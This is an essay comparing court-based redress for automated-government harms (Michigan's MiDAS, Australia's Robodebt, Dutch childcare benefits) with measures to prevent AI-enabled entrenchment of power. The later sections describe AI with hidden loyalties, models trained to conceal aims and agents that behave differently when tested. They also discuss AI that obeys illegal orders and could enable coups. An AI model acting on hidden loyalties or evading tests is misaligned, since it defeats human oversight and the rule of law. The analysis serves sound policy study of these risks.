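# Legal Redress for Individual Harms versus Prevention of Irreversible Lock-in

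## What a legal remedy does and what lock-in means

Legal redress and the prevention of lock-in are two ways of protecting people against abuses of power, including those that governments and companies commit with artificial intelligence (AI). Under legal redress, a person whose rights have been violated can sue, and a judge can order a remedy such as money, release, the reversal of a decision, or an end to the conduct. Prevention of lock-in aims to stop a ruler, a company or an AI system from becoming so secure in its power that no court could undo what it had done. Civil-liberties and human-rights advocates have mostly worked through redress, while writers on catastrophic AI risk want safeguards in place before the harm occurs.

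Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which used an automated fraud-detection system called MiDAS, told him that he had been ineligible, that he had misled the agency, and that he owed $19,910. He protested online. The hearings office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency reviewed the information he had submitted, declared its own findings void, and later returned the money. Bauserman and other claimants also sued. Four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people with such claims could seek damages from the state, and three months later the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement.

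Suppose a similar program stops a woman's benefits in a country whose government uses AI to monitor its officials and do much of their work. Only the head of government controls these systems. She sues, and a judge orders the agency to resume payment. The head of government doesn't want her paid, so the payment software sends her nothing, and any clerk who might have paid her by hand knows that the monitoring system would report it within the hour. Her loss is no larger than Bauserman's and her legal argument may be just as good, but she gets nothing. In time, the government stops letting such cases reach a judge.

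### The five links of a remedy

A legal remedy requires a harm that someone can detect, a victim able to sue, evidence, an independent judge, and someone who obeys the judgment.

Bauserman knew he had been harmed because the agency wrote to him and then took his refund. By the time Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, told the agency that he had not received its earlier messages, it had assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. Other harms are even harder to detect. A person who is under secret surveillance, or whom a hiring model ranked too low for an interview, may never learn enough to complain.

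People who know about a harm may still be unable to sue over it. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a sufficient injury of their own, and must also file in time. Karl Williams, the third named plaintiff in Michigan, filed too late because he had not sued within six months of losing his property. The same time limit restricted the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. Cost keeps many more people out of court. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and to scattered groups whose losses are large in total but too small individually to justify a lawsuit.

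By the end of the Michigan case, the mediator who helped to settle it had records of how many people the system had affected, how much money the agency had seized and how much it had already refunded. A case can be very hard to prove when the defendant holds the only records. Curl and Rozenshtein describe this problem for psychological harms from AI products, where the companies under suspicion often control the data on how people use the products.

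The defendant is often the state, so the judge must be someone the defendant cannot instruct or dismiss. Judicial review is a court's power to examine whether an official act is lawful and to set it aside. The Michigan plaintiffs invoked their right to due process, which requires the state to give a person notice, reasons and a fair hearing before, or soon after, taking something from them. As well as errors in the fraud findings, they alleged that the agency had taken their money without giving them a meaningful chance to answer. A federal court in Tennessee ruled on a related failure in August 2024. It found that an automated eligibility system was partly to blame for thousands of people wrongly losing Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, StateScoop reported. Grusin and Edwards (2024), writing from the plaintiffs' side in *Case Explainer*, list barriers to legally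 required hearings among the program's flaws.

A judge who finds a violation must choose a remedy. Damages are money for a loss the victim has already suffered. An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it, and a preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending. The Michigan justices disagreed about who decides when the state must pay damages. The majority reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is no right at all, and allowed damages unless the constitution gives enforcement of that right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a claim for money, though he accepted that courts may issue injunctions against unconstitutional acts.

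A court has no treasury or army, so both kinds of order depend on officials to pay the money, free the prisoner or shut down the program. Lawyers in a working democracy seldom need to dwell on this dependence. In Michigan, for example, the attorney general herself announced the settlement and called it fair compensation.

In the imagined case, the woman knew of her harm, sued, proved her claim and found an honest judge, but the remedy failed because the entrenched government did not obey the judgment. Outside bodies can fix many other failures. A legislature can lengthen a six-month time limit, and a higher court can correct a timid judge's ruling. A government that can ignore judgments without consequence is harder to deal with, because it may also control the bodies that would fix the problem. The earlier steps then fail too. People stop bringing suits that change nothing, agencies stop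 keeping records that nobody can demand, and the government replaces judges who persist.

AI matters here because obedience to the law has so far depended on people. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains why a US president's subordinates sometimes resist: their incentives differ from the president's, the law protects them if they refuse illegal orders, and a later president might prosecute them if they comply. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. AI agents may lack these motives. Another Lawfare article argues that nobody can meaningfully punish AI agents, and *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for government agents that are not designed to follow the law. The South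 Korean episode is evidence only about how people behave, and the claims about AI are arguments about what such systems would make possible.

### Entrenchment, lock-in and what can be reversed

Entrenchment means changes that make those in power, or their rules, hard to remove by ordinary political and legal means. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish two forms. Formal entrenchment alters the legal rules of political change, as when a party redraws electoral districts to keep its seats or a legislature tries to pass a statute that its successors cannot repeal. Functional entrenchment keeps those rules but changes which groups have the political strength to use them. Their leading example is a 2011 Wisconsin law that sharply limited collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had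 endorsed the Republican governor.

On their account, courts and scholars are suspicious of formal entrenchment but mostly ignore functional entrenchment, although the two can produce the same result. Close legal scrutiny of election rules can therefore still miss a good deal of entrenchment.

Entrenchment is not always an abuse. Constitutions entrench rights so that a passing majority cannot repeal them. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security, the US public pension program, so that later politicians would find it impossible to scrap, even though no special legal barrier protects it. Levinson and Sachs doubt that the concept of entrenchment has clear limits. Anyone who proposes to prevent entrenchment therefore has to specify which kind they mean and what is being entrenched.

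Lock-in is the extreme case of entrenchment, in which the people subject to it have no workable way to reverse it for a very long time. Writers on the long-term future often define the word differently. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it in terms of prediction. An important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in when real uncertainty about it gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. The paper claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. It avoids the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in occurs once key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change", because that definition requires deciding whose ability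 to make the change counts.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls the predictive definition the best available but concedes that it gives no sharp cutoff. The essay also identifies a case that a definition based on impossibility would miss, in which rulers could change course at any time but never do. This case is central to a dispute about legal remedies. It is the reason to define lock-in from the position of the people subject to it, who have no more recourse against a ruler who will not relent than against one who cannot. This definition is somewhat vague, since "workable" and "very long" both call for judgment.

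An arrangement can be hard to reverse without being irreversible, and the word "irreversible" can describe either an injury or a regime. Often only one of the two is irreversible. An agency can repay a seized tax refund with interest, but it cannot give a patient back the treatment she missed while she had no health coverage, even if the state restores her coverage within a month and the courts work perfectly. Lawyers call harm that later money could not make good "irreparable harm." Nazi Germany committed murders that could not be undone, although the regime itself proved reversible. Its admirers spoke of a thousand-year empire, but foreign armies, rather than any legal process, ended it after twelve years.

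An arrangement that is reversible at first can gradually become irreversible. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group could first secure its position for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries, with no sharp moment at which lock-in occurs. If they are right, ordinary law could intervene only early on, when the arrangement looks least like a catastrophe and the evidence against it is weakest.

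### Rights law before the harm

Lawyers call a measure ex ante if it operates before harm occurs and ex post if it operates afterwards. A good deal of rights law is preventive, so this distinction does not cleanly separate courts and rights from safeguards against lock-in.

The search warrant is the plainest example of a legal control that acts before harm occurs. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police who want to search a home must ordinarily get a judge's approval first. They must swear to the facts, show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, and specify the place to be searched and the things they are looking for. If the judge refuses, they may not search. The judge decides before the search can harm anyone, and usually without the target's knowledge, so the control does not depend on a victim detecting a violation and suing. It still depends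 on evidence, an independent judge, and police who accept the decision. A government that ignores court judgments can also ignore a judge's refusal to issue a warrant, so acting early does not by itself remove the weakness that lets a government entrench itself.

Other rules apply without a case-by-case decision. Human-rights law forbids torture whatever an official's reasons, and some US cities, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, have banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. Constitutions divide lawmaking, administration and judging among separate bodies. This separation of powers is a structural safeguard, a standing rule that limits what power-holders can do whether or not they have harmed anyone.

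Legal remedies can come early enough to prevent further harm. In a passage reproduced by the Carter Center, the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights, considers that an effective remedy may in some circumstances require interim measures to avoid continuing violations. Even a damages award, which compensates one victim, gives the next potential defendant a reason to be careful.

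Redress and prevention also overlap because entrenchment can begin with acts that a court could stop. In the imagined country, someone first had to dismiss the officials who objected to the monitoring system, and if those dismissals were unlawful, each official had a claim. US courts have in some cases struck down election rules that seemed designed to shield incumbents from competition, and under long-standing legal doctrine, legislatures lack the power to pass unrepealable statutes. A judge who hears such a case early may prevent entrenchment by deciding an ordinary lawsuit.

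The dispute is over whether to rely first on legal remedies or on prevention, and which drawbacks to accept. Curl and Rozenshtein find preventive measures more valuable where harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, but warn that such measures require someone to predict the harm and may forbid too much. Waiting lets a society learn what the harm is, but people are hurt in the meantime. Developers pay for prevention first and usually pass the costs on to customers. Efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them can also require concentrating power in whoever enforces the restrictions.

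Three positions follow from different judgments about those drawbacks. Advocates of redress would rely mainly on courts, due process and remedies for identified victims. Those who want to prevent entrenchment start from the worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that loyal AI could free a ruler from needing other people's cooperation. They would put structural safeguards in place before anyone gains that kind of control. Civil-liberties critics of prevention distrust preventive power, meaning authority to restrict, inspect or license conduct because of harm it might cause. They fear that whoever holds this power will abuse it.

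## The case for courts, due process and redress after harm

Human-rights law treats an effective remedy as a right in itself. Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under the treaty are violated, even if the violator acted in an official capacity. A competent authority must decide the claim, and the state must enforce any remedy granted. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar guarantee. The European Court of Human Rights requires the remedy to be effective in practice as well as in law, and in *Kudła v Poland* (2000) it held that people must have a remedy for legal proceedings that take too long.

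American plaintiffs get little direct help from either treaty. The United States is not a party to the European convention, and when it ratified the covenant in 1992 it declared that the covenant's rights would not by themselves be enforceable in US courts. People like Bauserman therefore rely on state and federal constitutions.

### Why advocates trust courts

Advocates of redress prefer courts partly because of how courts establish facts. An agency that accuses someone of fraud in court has to produce its evidence, and the accused, who has a strong reason to look for mistakes, can challenge it. An official who assesses a risk in advance may hear only from the company that wants permission or the agency that wants the power.

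A judge also has an easier question to answer than an official deciding whether to restrict a technology. In a benefits case, the judge might have to decide whether a woman earned a certain sum in a certain fortnight, and can settle that from her payslips. The official has to forecast whether the technology will cause a disaster in ten years. Officials who restrict it may never find out that they were wrong, because they can credit the restriction when no disaster happens.

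A ruling for one plaintiff can protect people who never sue. Since the Michigan Supreme Court allowed Bauserman's claim for damages, others in the state whose constitutional rights an agency violates have been able to cite the decision. It may also lead an agency's lawyers to advise it to stop a violation before anyone else has to sue.

Advocates also value courts because people with little influence can use them to hold the powerful to account. Elections favor large groups, and people accused of cheating on welfare are seldom a large or popular group. A minister can ignore their letters, but any one of them can sue, and the department must then explain itself to her in public, on the same terms as it would to a bank. Where courts work, the government therefore can't treat anyone worse than the law lets it treat the person with the least influence.

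### What EFF asked of Congress

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group with 35 years of experience in litigation and policy debates, applied this outlook to government AI in June 2026. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, its senior policy analyst told a House subcommittee that EFF opposes the use of generative AI for mass government surveillance (Guariglia, 2026). He argued that much of Americans' protection used to come from the difficulty of following anyone. Tracking one person took many hours of work, and nobody could retrace that person's movements from the year before. An AI model can now combine website visits, social media activity and phone locations to infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque, and officials need no probable cause to run the analysis.

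He also objected to the secrecy. When intelligence agencies buy AI from private companies, government classification and the vendor's trade secrets together prevent plaintiffs and independent auditors from seeing the training data, how the system reaches its conclusions, or what the agency uses it for. The public may never learn of a mistake or an illegal act.

Guariglia asked Congress for two immediate steps. One was to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying digital data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The other was to reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the National Security Agency compels companies to hand over communications. These include Americans' messages, and the FBI has searched them for several thousand Americans without a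 warrant. He also wanted a statute governing classified information, so that the executive branch would no longer decide alone what Congress may see, and a government commitment to disclose software flaws instead of keeping them secret for spying.

He wanted nearly the opposite for companies, arguing that developers should be free to release new models without the government's permission because officials can deal with novel security risks by hardening insecure government systems.

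Most of the measures EFF wants from the state would, like warrants, apply before any harm occurs. EFF disagrees with writers on lock-in about whom to restrain. It would restrict the government and make it accountable to judges and legislators, while leaving developers alone. Securing government systems is a reasonable defense against hackers, but it doesn't help if the government uses those systems against the public. To prevent that, EFF relies on surveillance limits that the same government would have to obey.

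### Three automated systems

Large cases from three countries with independent courts help show how well redress works. In each, the government wrongly demanded money from people on benefits, with the help of automated systems.

MiDAS, the Michigan system that flagged Bauserman, compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated many mismatches as fraud. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If no satisfactory answer arrived, it issued a fraud finding and a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The $20 million settlement covers automated findings made between October 1, 2013 and August 31, 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful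 unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023).

The agency says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). About 3,000 of them shared the settlement, and Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that they would get back more than 100 percent of what the agency had wrongly claimed. Many of the other 37,000 had never paid anything or had already received refunds, but the court's time limit excluded some who had lost money. The judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payment expected before April, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Some of the accused had already filed for bankruptcy when Attorney General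 Dana Nessel conceded, in an announcement by the State of Michigan (2023), that the money could not undo the hardships.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was about ten times larger. From July 2015 to November 2019, the federal government took benefit recipients' income from tax records, spread it evenly across the period, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and drew benefits for the other half. Averaging gave him an income of A$650 in every fortnight, so he seemed to have hidden A$650 each time he truthfully reported earning nothing. Unless he could explain the difference, the government claimed he owed it money. Officials took it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

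The Australian government raised unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each.

Contested hearings worked as advocates expect, with an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejecting income averaging as proof of a debt. The government's internal procedures did much worse. Its lawyers had doubted the method in 2014, yet the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. But the tribunal's first-level rulings bound the department only in the individual case, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to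 know that the tribunal kept rejecting the method. The department continued using it until November 2019, when a class action began and the government conceded in a separate Federal Court case, brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt was invalid.

The class action first settled for about A$112 million on top of refunds, and class members received that money in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not had when they settled. The documents supported a much more serious allegation, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two class members sought to appeal, the parties negotiated, and on June 23, 2026 Justice Beach set aside the old settlement orders and approved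 up to A$475 million more in compensation.

Most victims from whom the government collected money on an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to can claim for the first time. People who received a notice but whose eventual debt was not based on averaging get nothing. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered. The first payments should go out before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, and the last individually assessed ones by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

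**The Netherlands.** The Dutch tax administration pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. Software played a smaller part than in Michigan because officials made the decisions. The officials sometimes stopped payments to everyone who used a childminding agency they suspected. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her small share of the costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

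These parents had access to independent judges, and the judges ruled against them. The administrative division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019. The national ombudsman had already reported in 2017 on 232 families whose payments had ended in 2014. Also in 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, advised that the agency had wronged these families and should compensate them. Parliament did not see her memo until 2020. The Dutch case counts against the claim that courts reliably get the facts and the law right, although it also shows how much judges depend on what the government tells them.

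The first of those families received compensation at the end of 2019. By the end of 2025 the government had recognized 43,753 parents as victims and paid more than €1.7 billion in its main forms of compensation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. The average award after a full assessment was about €40,400. The whole operation, including other payments and support, had cost about €6.9 billion.

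Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a house they had to sell. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 had done so by June 2026 and that the government expected about 26,000. Only about 3,300 of these claims had concluded by March. The ministry aims to finish paying by the end of 2027 and has moved claims away from an expert committee that would have needed another ten to twenty years. The Dutch government accepts that no sum can fully make up for its errors to some parents and children. Authorities placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, though this does not show that the benefit demands caused the placements.

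| | Michigan: MiDAS | Australia: Robodebt | Netherlands: childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Treated mismatched records as fraud and added penalties | Averaged income across fortnights and billed the difference | Scored parents for risk; officials reclaimed whole years of benefit |
| People affected | About 40,000 wrongly accused | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | 43,753 recognized victims by end of 2025 |
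| Start of harm | October 2013 | July 2015 | 2014 for the first group compensated; 2005 for the earliest cases |
| Intervention | Lawsuits in 2015; state Supreme Court rulings in 2019 and 2022 | Tribunal rulings during the scheme; Federal Court in November 2019; Royal Commission in 2022–23 | Ombudsman in 2017; Council of State in October 2019; parliamentary inquiry in 2020 |
| Money paid or approved | $20 million | A$751 million to refund; A$112 million in 2022; up to A$475 million approved in 2026 | More than €1.7 billion in main compensation by end of 2025 |
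| Never repaired, or still open | Some people who lost money missed the time limit; bankruptcies | Deaths and lasting illness; nothing for people with notices but no averaged debt | Most claims for further losses; damage to families |
| First harm to first compensation | About 10½ years | About 7 years | 5 to 6 years |

The last row counts compensation but not refunds of money that a government had wrongly taken. Refunds sometimes came earlier, as in Australia, where they began in 2020, about five years after Robodebt started. Of the three figures, the Dutch one understates the delay most, because it follows the first group to receive anything. A parent with a claim from 2005 waited at least fourteen years.

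Courts, tribunals and inquiries helped to end all three practices and recovered large sums. But they took so long that the practices continued for years and affected hundreds of thousands of people. An advocate of redress can fairly reply that no regulator stopped these practices sooner. In Australia, the government itself designed the scheme and misdescribed it to Cabinet, and an official with the power to approve such systems in advance might well have approved this one.

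### A settlement that changed police rules

A lawsuit over one arrest did more to prevent similar harm than the $20 million in Michigan could do by itself. In January 2020, Detroit police mistakenly arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. They arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. A facial-recognition search using a blurry image from the shop's security video had produced his old driver's license photo as a possible match. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo lineup.

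Williams sued in 2021, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan's law school. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules. Detroit police now need independent evidence to arrest someone identified by facial recognition, or picked by a witness from a lineup that followed directly from a facial-recognition result. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

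Williams's settlement gave everyone in Detroit a protection he had sued for, but it does not bind other police forces or set a precedent. It also came too late for Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police wrongly arrested her after another false match in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant and Williams's case was still in progress.

### What blocks redress under independent courts

Williams found out about the software because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong, but most people never hear such a remark. A letter that stops a benefit usually gives a legal ground for the decision but doesn't say whether a model flagged the file, so the recipient doesn't know what to challenge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes the reasons for a decision from who was responsible for it, and outsiders need to understand both before they can hold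 the government to account. Automation can hide both. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Secrecy keeps some people from getting redress even when they know, or strongly suspect, what happened to them. Under the state secrets privilege, the US government can ask a judge to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The judge may dismiss the case if it cannot go on without that evidence. In 2008, the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed *Jewel v. NSA*, a challenge to mass surveillance of communications. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2019 because the plaintiffs could not prove, without touching on state secrets, that the government had collected their own messages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, so almost fourteen years of litigation ended without a final ruling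 on whether the surveillance was lawful.

Official immunity protects the people who made the decision. In the United States, an official sued for violating someone's constitutional rights can usually claim qualified immunity, which blocks damages unless the right was already "clearly established" at the time. In practice the plaintiff often needs an earlier case with similar facts, and when the technology is new there may not be one. A court may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unlawful, which leaves the next plaintiff without an earlier case too. Cities cannot claim this immunity, but a plaintiff who sues a city must show that its policy or custom caused the violation. States have broader protection against claims for money, which is why the Michigan ruling on damages mattered.

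Australian law creates a similar difficulty in a different way. The second Robodebt settlement added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires victims to show that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. It took a Royal Commission to get that proof from the government's own files.

Redress through the courts is also expensive. Few lawyers will take on a national government over A$2,000, so the Robodebt victims needed a class action, and the second round needed a commercial funder. Justice Beach awarded the funder A$35 million out of the compensation. On top of the compensation, the government must pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme.

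Winning in court doesn't guarantee prompt redress. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had set the compensation agency a deadline to decide a parent's case 17,937 times, and according to the Tweede Kamer document it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five. Judges backed their orders with financial penalties. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive, and Palmen, by then the state secretary in charge of compensation, conceded in the Ministerie van Financiën letter that the system had been unable to handle the numbers and had not complied with the law. The agency missed the deadlines because it could not examine so many old cases one by one, not because anyone in that government was defying the courts.

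Speeding up the process caused errors in both directions. A quick initial check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later found to be victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Palmen called that account incorrect and incomplete, because the administration's mailing records show that it sent parents a standard letter, but not whether or how they replied. She also refused to reopen the assessments, so the dispute will probably stay unresolved. After ten years or more, the careful fact-finding that makes courts attractive may no longer be possible.

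### Repairing remedies

Defenders of redress accept most of this but argue that nearly every obstacle is a rule or a budget that a legislature can change. It can require agencies to tell people when software contributed to a decision, make the government pay the other side's legal fees when it loses, and let victims claim from the state so that an official's personal immunity no longer decides the case. It could also pass EFF's proposed statute on classified information. Defenders add that a preventive regulator would face these problems too, since it would also depend on what agencies and companies disclosed and could be just as slow as the Dutch compensation agency.

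The cases support this reply. Michigan's highest court let people seek damages despite the state's opposition, and Australia reopened a settlement five years after a judge had approved it, once better evidence came out. But in all three countries the government eventually admitted it was wrong and funded compensation. The cases are therefore good evidence about how to improve remedies under governments like those, but very weak evidence about what would happen under a government that doesn't want the remedies to work.

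Caputo proposes repairs specific to AI. An agency that used a model in a decision would have to keep a file on the model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and a reviewing court could examine that file. If an update changed the model enough to amount to a new rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Courts would also defer less to an agency's claim of expertise and more to proof that it had audited the system against set standards.

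He doubts that more of the existing kind of procedure would help. When US regulators recently changed a single number in an air-quality standard, they took three years, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. An audit of a system, by contrast, can cover many decisions at once.

That efficiency is a small concern for advocates of redress, because an audit measures how often a system is right overall. If Robodebt's method had been 99 percent accurate, it would still have billed more than 4,000 of its 433,000 targets for money they did not owe, and each of them would have needed a hearing about their own payslips. Caputo's model file has a different limitation, which is that the agency must start keeping it when it first uses the system. A court cannot later order an agency to produce test results that nobody recorded, so at least this part of a working remedy has to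 be in place before anyone is harmed.

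## The case for preventing entrenchment before it happens

Keeping a file on an AI model is a small thing to require in advance. Writers who worry about lock-in want much more, because they doubt that courts will always have someone to carry out their orders. Several authors contribute to the argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A legal remedy works only if institutions carry it out.
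2. Those institutions depend on people who can refuse to cooperate with the powerful, and on rivals who can resist them.
3. Advanced AI could remove that dependence.
4. The resulting power could last for a very long time.
5. Protection must therefore be in place before anyone gains such power.

The missed court deadlines in the Netherlands are strong evidence that remedies depend on institutions. The other steps in the argument are more open to dispute.

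### Power that depends on other people

Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a state needs its population for labor, taxes and soldiers, and that even routine tax collection relies on most people paying voluntarily. The paper distinguishes explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because governments and companies cannot function without their work. A totalitarian state may hold no fair elections, but it still needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

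Large projects have needed many people too. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar of Forethought for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable.

Countries whose governments need their citizens less provide some evidence that this dependence matters. Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue a "rentier state". Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments are freer to ignore their citizens, who pay little tax and take less part in politics, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception. It earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already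 one when the oil was found, with a parliament and courts that could control how the government used the money. That supports the case for early safeguards, although Norway's government has also always needed Norwegian soldiers and civil servants.

People who could refuse to take part in atrocities often don't. The Khmer Rouge relied on human beings to kill a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and a foreign rival, the Vietnamese army, drove it from power. A ruler's need for human cooperation is therefore a weak safeguard against atrocity, but it does force the ruler to keep enough people willing, and it gives opponents someone to win over.

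### Three ways AI could remove the dependence

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely seen even an attempt. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published in April 2025, attributes that rarity to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI that followed a leader's orders could do the work of soldiers and officials, the leader would no longer need the cooperation of people who might resign in protest or refuse to fire on a crowd.

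The report identifies three risk factors. The most visible is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, meaning it follows that person's instructions even when they are illegal. Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so requiring military AI to obey the head of state may sound proper. The designers have to decide what the system should do when the head of state and the legislature disagree about what is legal. Military leaders may be reluctant to let a machine make that judgment, and in a war or an emergency they may deploy the system before anyone has settled the question.

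A system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the government that bought it while serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. According to a Forethought paper from April 2025, this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and it would be very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. The paper's concern is a later stage, when AI does most of the work of building new AI and few people can see what goes into it.

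Better detection might keep pace, but current AI agents can often tell when someone is testing them and behave differently as a result (Kolt, 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*).

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a handful of people can use far more capable systems than anyone else. Companies already run new models internally for months before releasing them. A company may have good reason to withhold a dangerous model from the public, since criminals could misuse it, but the company's leaders can still use it. Their advantage would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside auditors would have weaker tools.

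Much of this is conjecture. The Forethought paper acknowledges that all three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. Forecasts of when AI might reach the required level are unreliable. In one survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047. The same survey put the 50 percent date for automating all human occupations at 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

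The reply is that AI has continued to improve and that institutions can stop depending on people one office at a time. Kolt reports that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, said in December 2025 that the agent had written all of his contributions to the product over the previous thirty days. Kolt also cites reporting from January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations using AI. These examples concern desk work, and one engineer's account of his own product is weak evidence even about that. But many people deal with the state through officials who do desk work, and Michigan's much simpler fraud-detection program already gave no clerk the chance to object. The premise is already partly true of officials who process claims, but it remains a forecast about armies, which would also need machines able to do a soldier's physical work.

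### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to entrenchment that is slower than a coup and has no culprit, because nobody plots to take power. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A ministry does the same to save money, and an army does it to keep up with a foreign one. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, and those who hold out fall behind.

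The paper starts with the current US economy, where pay for labor has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Companies produce what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to cater to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The same companies could use their growing wealth to influence the government that might otherwise have protected workers, so people's loss of influence in one area would lead to losses in others.

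In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have steadily less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities, for example because AI-run businesses have bid up the price of land and energy. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted most of the law, people might be unable to follow it without AI help. A woman contesting a benefits decision made by one AI system would then need another to explain it.

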